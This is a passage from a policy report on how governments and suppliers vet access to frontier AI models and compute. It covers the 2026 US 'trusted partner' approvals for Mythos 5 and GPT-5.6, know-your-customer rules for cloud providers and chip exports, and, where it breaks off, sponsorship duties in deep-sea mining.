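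On 26 June Lutnick exempted some users of Mythos 5 from the licence requirement. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that an annex to his letter listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place to let "certain trusted partners" use the model. He approved the list and reserved the right to change it at any time, but the published accounts of the letter don't explain who drew it up or how an institution could get onto it.

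The exemption covered the foreign employees of every listed institution. A German engineer could therefore use Mythos 5 at a listed American bank but not at an unlisted company. The government approved the employer and let it choose which staff got access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their own programmes.

Lutnick's letter did not expand access to Fable 5, although Fable was weaker than Mythos. That would make sense if officials were relying on trust in the users. They could approve about a hundred institutions for Mythos, but Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, too many to approve one by one.

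Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as citing the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks" the models now presented (the risk that they would reach the wrong hands). Anthropic could now lawfully give access to organisations that were not on Lutnick's list. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) complains that the administration never explained what had changed to make the models safe.

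### The preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but limited the initial release at the government's request. Its announcement described a preview for "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). That wording suggests that OpenAI chose the partners and told officials who they were, but Semafor described the partners as government-approved.

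Whether officials approved those partners or only received their names matters if one later misuses the model. Officials who only received the names may not have checked anyone. Approval would mean they made some judgement, but neither account includes their criteria.

On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The approval covered the model itself and made the list of preview partners largely irrelevant. OpenAI had complied with a request, and the order's voluntary framework did not exist yet, so an excluded customer had no formal decision to appeal.

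### The trusted partner list and the secret framework

In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that future rollouts would need explicit government approval for each partner. A source told CNBC that the White House would decide which companies got access through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software flaws. The June order had called for such a clearinghouse, but only to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

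The administration finished the framework by its August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. Various officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. During the government's 30 days with a model, the framework calls for a high-security environment and detailed logs of who uses the model. Axios could not establish which trusted partners would get access next, or whether they could include a foreign government.

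De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, reported roughly 100 approved organisations in early August and found no published eligibility criteria. In September, The Information described membership as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

That month the administration also reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, until US officials had tested them. The institute could still test the models afterward, but it could have very little time to do so before release. If a developer planned to release a model 35 days after finishing it and the US review took the full 30 days, the institute would have five. Before launching Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic had worked with both the US government and the UK institute to test its safeguards.

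The order puts the US government ahead of "other trusted partners", so the request fits that sequence only if the institute counts as a trusted partner. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developer could in principle refuse a request, but it might hesitate after Anthropic's experience in June.

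| Step | Who proposed the users | Who approved them | Legal basis | Criteria and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Unspecified | Developers and government together | Voluntary cooperation | A general purpose; no enforceable right |
| Directive of 12 June | Anthropic, if it applied for licences | Commerce Department | Export control law | No reasons given |
| Mythos 5 list, 26 June | Unclear | Lutnick | Exemption from the licence requirement | No published criteria; open to change at any time |
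| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | Apparently OpenAI | The government, according to Semafor | Government request | No published criteria |
| Trusted partners, from July | Unclear | The White House, according to CNBC's source | Voluntary framework | No published criteria |
| UK institute, September | No new users | No new users | Government request | No known criteria |

### From October to December

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). In November, PBS News published an Associated Press report, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be independent within the department, which is part of the reason to trust its tests. If the same office also influenced the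 list of trusted partners, it would have a role in approving both models and users.

The latest commitments concern the companies' own controls. On 3 December the task force met with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had signed a voluntary accord with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. None of the commitments it describes covers who may use the companies' models.

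### The government's case

The administration's best argument for vetting users is that it knows things AI developers don't. Semafor reports that officials worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Such a company could pass every check in an ordinary application because it has real offices, a genuine business and critical networks to protect, and an AI developer has no intelligence service to uncover hidden ties. But the government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether it was right about this provider.

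Officials also want early access to go where an attack would do most damage. The June order instructs the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, and gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. A developer looking for large customers might overlook these organisations. The more than 100 institutions on Lutnick's list included major companies, but the accounts of his letter don't show whether any were rural hospitals.

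The administration answers the charge of licensing by saying that participation is voluntary. Its officials also point to their speed. A Commerce Department spokesman told Semafor that addressing the concerns about Anthropic had taken "just two weeks."

"Voluntary" describes the order accurately, but it is a less convincing description of OpenAI's choice on 26 June, two weeks after the government had forced the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, offline. The Center for American Progress calls the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every later release. A company that agrees under those conditions may have decided freely, but its agreement doesn't show that it thought the request was justified.

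### The critics' case

Critics object most to the secrecy, which could hide favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the government secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over a defence contract. Sexton compares Fable 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, and asks whether a jailbreak report about OpenAI's model would have led to the same order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the directive came after release and rested on no agreed threshold for danger.

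Others think the framework's secrecy favours incumbents. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies and mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. The harm to open-source developers may be limited, since the framework reportedly excludes open models. A small company that builds closed models is worse off, because it can't plan for a review whose terms only its larger competitors have seen. A firm that wants to be a trusted partner doesn't know whether it can apply or what to put in its application.

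The exclusion of open models also limits what any list of approved users can achieve. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model in July, and CNBC reported that it had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, warned that "the rest of the world won't play by our rules". An organisation that the US government rejects can use such a model without permission. A restricted model could still be better at hacking than the open ones, though, because overall performance may not reflect that skill.

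American allies have a different complaint. Semafor reports that European officials are frustrated by their new dependence on decisions made in Washington. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out that the EU joined a US-led effort to secure AI supply chains while the White House was restricting Europe's access to frontier models, and concludes that allies will count as trusted partners only in some cases. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the choice of users is increasingly made outside open politics, and connects this with a wider tendency to treat frontier AI as a security matter.

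### What an approval asserts

Government approval of an organisation might mean that the organisation is trustworthy, that its work needs the model, or only that officials found no reason to object. Most of the public evidence fits the second or third meaning better than the first, although the label "trusted partner" suggests the first.

The June order ties early access to securing critical infrastructure. This is a test of need, like Anthropic's criterion for Project Glasswing. For GPT-5.6, sharing the names with the government would be consistent with a check for objections. Lutnick's letter of 26 June comes closest to a finding that recipients can be trusted, but the Commerce Department evaluated the models' diversion risks, and the published parts of the letter contain no finding about any particular bank or agency.

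A government check for objections can still be useful. Suppose a developer proposes 100 organisations, two of which have hidden ties to a hostile intelligence service. If officials recognise one and remove it, the share of compromised organisations falls from 2% to about 1%. Only a government could have made that check. But it would not have removed organisations with careless staff or weak login security, so a developer that treated the remaining 99 as fully vetted might skip checks that nobody else had made.

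Approval also places few duties on the government. Lutnick kept the power to remove an institution, but neither the June order nor the published parts of his letter commit officials to supervising how approved organisations use the model. If officials later learn that an approved organisation has been compromised, their approval is valuable only if they tell Anthropic, and nothing in those texts requires them to. The order itself gives an injured outsider no claim, though that does not settle whether approval makes the state liable for harm.

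### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) deals most directly with the choice of users. It proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, publish criteria for trusted partners based on their function. Organisations could then see whether they qualified, and officials would find it harder to admit a favoured organisation that clearly didn't. The paper also proposes outside assessors for models, because the NSA Director currently both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. These assessors would come from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

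Criteria based on function would mainly test whether an organisation needs the model. They would favour a hospital, which is clearly critical infrastructure, but perhaps not the 40-person security firm that defends the hospital's network and could actually use the model. NIST would have to decide whether protecting critical infrastructure counts as part of running it. It would also need separate criteria for security and conduct if "trusted" is to mean more than "important".

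Adam Conner, who wrote both the Lawfare and Center for American Progress articles, wants Congress to act. In the Center for American Progress article, he suggests that Congress could give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards apply to restrictions on models, so they would affect the choice of users only indirectly. For example, a court reviewing the June directive might have asked why one company was on Lutnick's list and another wasn't. But if the government simply asked a developer to leave someone out, and the developer agreed, a court might have no restriction to review.

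Sexton's plan for Third Way would make the vetting of models mandatory. Private auditors licensed by the government would do it, or the Commerce Department's testing centre would, with its annual budget raised from $15 million to at least $100 million. He also wants models released in tiers, starting with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. That would turn the administration's stated preference into a rule, but Sexton doesn't explain who would choose the defenders or how those rejected could object. He wants evaluations of models to be as transparent as practicable, and applying the same standard to the choice of defenders would address much of the problem.

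De Mooy wants officials to give a developer a written explanation of any decision, a specified way out of the restriction and the right to appeal to another government authority. She frames these as rights for developers, but a company that the government keeps off the list needs them at least as much, since it may lose business without learning that officials considered it. When a decision relies on intelligence, explaining why a company failed could reveal how officials found out about its ties. De Mooy would allow narrow redactions for national security. Even if the company saw only part of the explanation, the second authority could still read the whole file and overturn a bad decision.

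## Know-your-customer checks on buyers of compute

The US government could approve users of Mythos 5 by name because it listed only about a hundred institutions. Cloud companies have far more customers, so proposals to control who gets compute usually require sellers to identify their buyers. The idea comes from know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking.

### How banks check their customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, summarise what US law requires of a bank. If a trading company, for example, wants to open an account, the bank must identify the company and its *beneficial owners*. The US Treasury defines these as people who own or control at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. If five people each held 20%, none of them would meet the ownership test, and the bank would have to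 find out who ran the business.

The bank also rates the customer's risk. A local bakery might need only the basic checks. A company from a country with weak controls on money laundering would face *enhanced due diligence*, which might include questions about where its money comes from. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it and reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury agency.

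The bank must check the company properly and report anything suspicious to the government, but it never vouches for the company. It can meet both duties even if the customer turns out to be a criminal.

Banks didn't take these duties seriously until regulators enforced them. Egan and Heim report that compliance was low from 1972 to 1985, while regulators ignored violations. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reporting, but customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums across several days or accounts. This is called *structuring* and is now a crime in itself. By one estimate, US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022, but that figure doesn't measure how much crime the checks prevent.

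### A usage threshold for compute

In 2023 US cloud companies had no duty to verify who a customer was before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese company that couldn't lawfully buy the chips could therefore rent them. Egan and Heim proposed know-your-customer checks on the largest customers, partly to close this gap and partly so that the government would know who was training the most capable models. They preferred this to banning Chinese customers from the cloud, because a provider can limit or shut off rented compute at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

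The checks would apply to customers whose total number of calculations passed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested an initial threshold of roughly the number used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. At the time, only a handful of models would have reached it. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at its data. A provider would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks.

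Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ calculations and a customer rents 5,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ a second and reach the threshold after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The first warning comes after 29 days and the second after 46, which leaves the provider 12 days to finish its checks. In practice, the provider would probably start them much earlier, because customers usually have to negotiate such large orders with its sales team.

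The provider would identify the company, its directors and its senior managers. For key personnel and beneficial owners, it would collect dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identification numbers. It would ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer sublet it to. It would also report to the government any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's suggested warning signs include a US sanctions listing, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. Some of their other signs, such as a senior manager's affiliation with a research institution from a country of concern, are much weaker evidence.

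A fixed threshold would work less well over time. As training budgets grow, more developers would cross it each year, including many whose models were by then unremarkable. More efficient algorithms would also let others build a model as capable as GPT-4 while staying below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore want the government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

Even a well-chosen threshold would miss the influenza laboratory. Fine-tuning a biology model on the laboratory's own measurements would probably take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4, so the cloud company would never run the checks. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some specialised models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons without needing massive compute, and they leave those risks to other safeguards. Compute KYC therefore could not replace the university's vouching for the laboratory.

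### What a cloud company can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers secure AI systems against theft, keep records, verify facts about customers and their work, and in some cases enforce the rules by denying compute.

These roles depend on what a provider can see. At a minimum, it has billing information and basic technical data about how a customer uses the hardware. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and to calculate how much compute the job has used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't currently verify what kind of data the model is trained on or whether the customer has tested it for dangerous abilities.

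This makes a customer's stated purpose hard to check. A company might say it is training a weather model while training one to find software flaws. Both are large training runs, so the bill could look the same. OpenAI can compare the influenza laboratory's queries with its declared project, but a cloud company usually can't make that kind of comparison. Heim and colleagues hope that *confidential computing*, which prevents even the provider from inspecting a customer's work, will eventually let customers prove particular facts about a training run without revealing the rest, though this needs more research.

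A customer can also hide the size of a project by splitting it among providers. If the customer in the example rented its chips equally from three providers, each would see only a third of the total, too little to trigger even the first warning. The providers could catch this by comparing records, but US antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what sharing is allowed, and cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two companies have in common.

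However, splitting compute is harder than splitting a bank deposit. Developers want their chips in one large cluster with fast connections, and a training run spread over three companies' data centres would lose much of that speed. The work of running a finished model is probably easier to divide, because separate copies can answer separate requests.

Companies that own their chips have no outside provider to check them. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house compute, so that a developer can't escape them by saying it isn't a customer. A company learns nothing by checking its own identity, so the useful part of KYC for in-house compute is the duty to report to the government. The government would have to trust the company's figures or inspect them.

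A provider may also sell compute to a reseller, which rents it to others. The provider then knows the reseller's name and total usage but not necessarily who is using the chips.

### The US proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), to carry out two executive orders. President Trump issued the first in January 2021, in response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them and quickly moved to new ones. President Biden's order of October 2023 added duties concerning resellers and AI training.

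The proposal covered *infrastructure as a service* (rented processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software), including free trials. Each US provider would have needed a Customer Identification Program, a written procedure for establishing who its customers were. The provider would have collected every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.

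Providers would have had to verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, using the Treasury's 25% ownership and control tests to identify those owners. They could have chosen their own methods, provided these gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer really was. If verification failed, a provider could have refused the account or monitored it more closely while trying again. It would also have needed a remedy for legitimate customers who failed the check. It would have had to keep its records for two years after a customer closed or last used the account.

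The proposed rule was both broader and narrower than Egan and Heim's scheme. A provider would have had to verify a foreign student renting one server, but not an American company training one of the world's most capable models. This focus on foreigners is understandable because the rule began as a measure against foreign hackers. But exempting Americans would also have given those hackers a reason to pose as Americans, and providers would have had to spot them from details they hadn't yet verified. The bureau asked for comments on whether those details would be enough to tell foreign customers from others.

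If the influenza laboratory belonged to an American university, the cloud company wouldn't have had to verify anyone, because the university would have been the customer. The visiting scholar, even if foreign, would have been neither the account holder nor an owner.

Providers were also responsible for their resellers. The proposal treated an American reseller as a provider in its own right, though it could adopt a larger provider's programme by agreement. An American provider could do business with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an identification programme of the same standard. The provider had to give the department a copy of that programme within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that the reseller wasn't following the programme, it had to end the relationship within 30 days. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces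 New Obligations* lists, among the grounds for ending a relationship, cases where the provider knew or should have known that the reseller had left identified problems unfixed.

The training reports applied to large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. A provider that knew a foreign customer was training such a model, or could train one, would have reported the customer's details and the existence of the training run. The department was to define these models later, possibly by the amount of training compute.

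Finally, the Commerce Secretary could have barred or restricted accounts held by a foreign person with a pattern of malicious use, or by people in a country where such use was common. The Secretary would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and publish the grounds. The measure would have taken effect 30 days later, which would have given a hacker time to move elsewhere. The department followed far less procedure when it restricted Mythos 5.

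Providers that broke the rules would have risked civil or criminal penalties. They would also have had to certify their programmes every year and state how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer. Those figures could have shown how well cloud KYC works in practice.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) questioned whether the checks would stop groups such as Volt Typhoon, Chinese state-sponsored hackers who used valid accounts to stay undetected for a long time. If hackers take over an account, the real owner has already passed the identity check. This objection is strong when the checks are meant to stop capable states. It is weaker for criminals who open their own accounts, because an identity check would at least give investigators somewhere to start. Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled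 Activities* reports a commercial objection that honest AI developers might move to foreign providers to avoid the checks.

### What became of the proposal

Akin Gump expected the bureau to issue a final rule, but it doesn't appear to have done so. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump had revoked Biden's order that January, removing much of the basis for the duties on resellers and training reports.

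The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year describes the bureau's three most important planned rules, and cloud KYC isn't among them. This suggests that the proposal had lost priority, though the omission isn't a formal withdrawal. In March 2026, the department withdrew a different draft rule, which, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), would have restricted exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world without US approval.

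### The rule in force since November 2026

The bureau has since introduced KYC for some cloud customers by a different route. For years it had not treated cloud computing as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to give the bureau power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers* reports that the Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November. The bureau instead used its existing powers to issue a rule that took effect on 19 November.

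Under the new rule, a supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to give a company from a restricted country more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts as coming from one of them if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The limit is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure of chip capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

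Egan and Heim's threshold counts calculations over time, while this one measures capacity. If the chips in the earlier example were H100s, the customer with 5,000 of them would exceed this limit on the first day. A customer with 740 would stay under it, but could perform about 9.3 × 10²⁴ calculations by running them for a year, which is 93% of the threshold in that example. A customer could therefore do a lot of training over a long period without anyone needing a licence. Splitting the chips between sites wouldn't necessarily keep a customer under the limit, because data centres that share workloads count as one.

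Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must look beyond their direct customers and ask whether a foreign data centre serves companies from restricted countries. The bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own KYC checks. If the data centre won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that keeps its customers secret may therefore be unable to buy chips.

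The rule also covers compute that reaches a restricted company through an intermediary, so a supplier may need to know who its customers' customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give suppliers or operators the right to ask for the information they need. Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

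The rule is much narrower than the 2024 proposal. It tests whether a large customer has ties to a restricted country, which a German or American criminal could easily pass. It also doesn't require identifying everyone who rents a server.

It is also uncertain whether the rule is legal. A trade lawyer cited in Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it "widely acknowledged" that the department couldn't enforce a regulation on remote access. The bureau stays closer to its usual powers by tying the licence to the supply of chips. But a data centre also needs permission if it begins serving a restricted company with chips it already has. That requirement looks easier to challenge, because the data centre may not be shipping anything.

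### Where compute rules rely on vouching

KYC and sponsorship overlap when a supplier relies on somebody else's check. Under the 2024 proposal, a foreign reseller would have identified its customers on behalf of the American provider. It would have vouched for their identity but not their conduct. The reseller would have had to maintain its identification programme, and could have lost its supply of compute if it failed to do so. The provider would also have risked penalties if it didn't act on evidence of that failure. This resembles the banking rule that lets a bank rely on another firm's checks but keeps the bank responsible for its customer.

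The November rule creates a longer chain. Suppose an American chipmaker sells to a data centre in Japan, which rents capacity to a cloud reseller in Singapore, which rents more than the 12-million limit to a research company. The reseller tells the data centre that the research company has no Chinese parent, and the data centre tells the chipmaker. If this information is wrong and the chipmaker had reason to know, it needed a licence for the sale, even though it has never dealt with the research company. It could reduce this risk by asking for the ownership documents as well as the data centre's summary.

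The rules on selling older chips to China come closest to sponsorship. In January 2026 the bureau stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, and began to consider applications case by case. The final rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires the exporter to certify that the buyer will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

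Here the exporter vouches for the buyer to the government, and the buyer gets the chips partly because of that assurance. The exporter also makes money from the sale, which is a more direct conflict of interest than a university has when it nominates its own scientists. The bureau requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips, to guard against false claims about them. The explanation published with the rule describes no independent test of the buyer's customer checks, although the exporter must set them out in its application.

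Export rules also allow advance approval of buyers. Under the bureau's *validated end-user* programme, approved buyers can receive certain goods without a separate licence for each shipment. The approval applies across suppliers, so each supplier doesn't have to assess the buyer from scratch. The bureau can also revoke it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the bureau removed three Chinese facilities from the programme at the end of 2025.

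Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the November rule abolished a version for data centres and introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. This is licensing more than sponsorship, because the government makes the decision itself. But a chipmaker that relies on the approval, much like a developer that relies on a university, needs to know what the approval covers and whether anyone is still checking that the buyer deserves it.

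The bureau also approves chip designers. In January 2025, its Due Diligence Rule introduced a KYC vetting form and a list of approved designers, whose chips factories could handle under easier terms. Tom's Hardware reports that the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce this rule, while Miller & Chevalier say it remains in effect. The second account is more convincing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), published in April, gave designers until 31 December to apply, and the bureau would be unlikely to do this for a scheme it had abandoned.

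In five countries, the location of a buyer's parent company partly substitutes for a sponsor. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Katten notes that recipients with American headquarters are exempt but must report monthly. An American parent gives the US government a company it can easily act against if something goes wrong, which it may lack with a local operator. But having an American parent doesn't show that a data centre in Malaysia has good security or honest staff.

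Chipmakers can also set their own conditions. Mint, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has indicated it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their AI chips to Chinese companies. A limit based on a share is crude because it ignores how many chips are rented. A data centre with 10,000 chips could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and comply, while one with 100 chips would break the limit by renting them 51.

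### How well intermediaries check

The best evidence from the chip trade comes from individual cases, and it suggests that collecting information about customers is not enough. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes chip-design tools, sold to a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center. According to Miller & Chevalier's summary, the bureau alleged that Cadence had reason to know this was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which was under export restrictions. Cadence's legal team noticed the warning signs and worked to drop the customer, but the company still exported to an associated organisation afterwards. Cadence admitted to conduct that included 61 violations, pleaded guilty in the criminal case and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million.

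Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the official inquiry prompted the decision rather than a routine customer check. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation, and the suspicion remains unproven.

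In a third case, the intermediary apparently knew who its customer was. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The operator reportedly bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer, in a deal worth about $100 million. A better identity check would not have stopped the deal, because the operator had no reason to turn the customer away. Under the November rule, that many chips would be at least three times the limit, and the supplier would need a licence if it knew about the customer.

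These cases became known because investigators or journalists looked into them, so we can't use them to estimate how often intermediaries check properly. As with universities, a regulator could get a better estimate by sending applications from invented customers with suspicious ownership to a random sample of cloud companies and resellers.

### KYC and sponsorship compared

A cloud company can use both methods for the same customer. If the influenza laboratory rented compute to fine-tune its model, the cloud company could use KYC to confirm that the university was real and had paid the bill. The university could then vouch for the ten people who would use the account, whom the cloud company might never have identified. Neither method would substitute well for the other, because a cloud company doesn't know the scientists and a university has little incentive to investigate its own ownership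 or funding.

| | KYC | Sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The supplier, or a reseller or other firm on which it relies | The sponsor checks the participant, and the access provider should check the sponsor |
| Whom they check | The customer and the people who own or control it | The people or organisation that will use the access |
| When | On opening an account or reaching a usage threshold, and again when something important changes | Before access begins, and afterwards if the sponsor has promised to supervise |
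| With what knowledge | Documents, payment details, ownership records and usage data | At best, direct experience of the participant's work and conduct; at worst, the same documents |
| Continuing duty | Set by law or regulation: usually to monitor, keep records and report to the authorities | Whatever the sponsor has promised, which may be nothing |
| Penalty for failure | Fines, prosecution or loss of the right to sell | Loss of reputation or access; payment for harm if the sponsor has agreed to it or the general law requires it |

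## What sponsors owe in three other regulated fields

AI sponsorship is too new to show how sponsors behave over many years, but deep-sea mining, British financial services and American defence contracting have relied on sponsors for longer. A state that sponsors a mining company promises to supervise it, a British financial firm answers for what its representatives do, and an American defence sponsor attests only that a company needs access to classified information. These roughly match the three promises a university might make about a visiting scholar.

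### Deep-sea mining

No state owns the seabed beyond national waters. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining there. A private company that wants to explore or mine needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of its home state. The state issues a certificate declaring that it "assumes responsibility" under the convention.

That phrase could mean supervision or payment. ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion by the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, interpreted it mainly as supervision. A state must do its utmost to make the company follow the rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the company will. The judges thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a private company, but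 also unsatisfactory to treat the company's conduct as none of the state's concern.

The care a state must take increases with the risk. Exploring for minerals is generally less risky than mining them, so a state has to supervise mining more strictly. The standard can also rise as scientists learn more. The state must pass laws, enforce them and keep them under review for as long as the company's contract lasts. It can't meet its duty just by signing its own contract with the company, because that contract may be secret and only the company could enforce it against the state.

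The state also has direct duties, such as assisting the Authority, taking precautions where the science is uncertain, and making sure that people harmed by pollution can seek compensation.

A state must pay for damage its company causes only if the state failed in its own duty and that failure contributed to the damage. The claimant must prove the connection. The company remains liable for harm from its own wrongful acts, and if it pays in full, the state owes nothing.

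Suppose a company causes $500 million of damage and can pay only $100 million. If the state neglected its inspections, and a claimant proves that proper inspections would have prevented the damage, the state is liable for the remaining $400 million. But if the state supervised carefully, or was careless in a way that made no difference, it owes nothing and the $400 million goes unpaid.

The Chamber acknowledged this gap. Some governments had argued that a sponsor should cover whatever its company couldn't pay, but the judges found no basis for this in the convention or in general international law. They suggested that the Authority consider setting up a trust fund to cover the unpaid part.

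Fifteen years later, governments are still negotiating the liability rules for commercial mining. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 16 July 2026* (2026) reports that many members of the Authority's Council called liability a key outstanding issue. Observers questioned draft wording that would recognize liability only to the Authority, since coastal states and other users of the sea could also have claims. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) lists environmental compensation as another unresolved issue.

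### Nauru, Tonga and The Metals Company

Nobody has yet mined the deep seabed commercially, so the rules on payment remain largely untested, but a dispute over exploration has tested the supervision of contractors. Nauru sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga sponsors Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), both owned by The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

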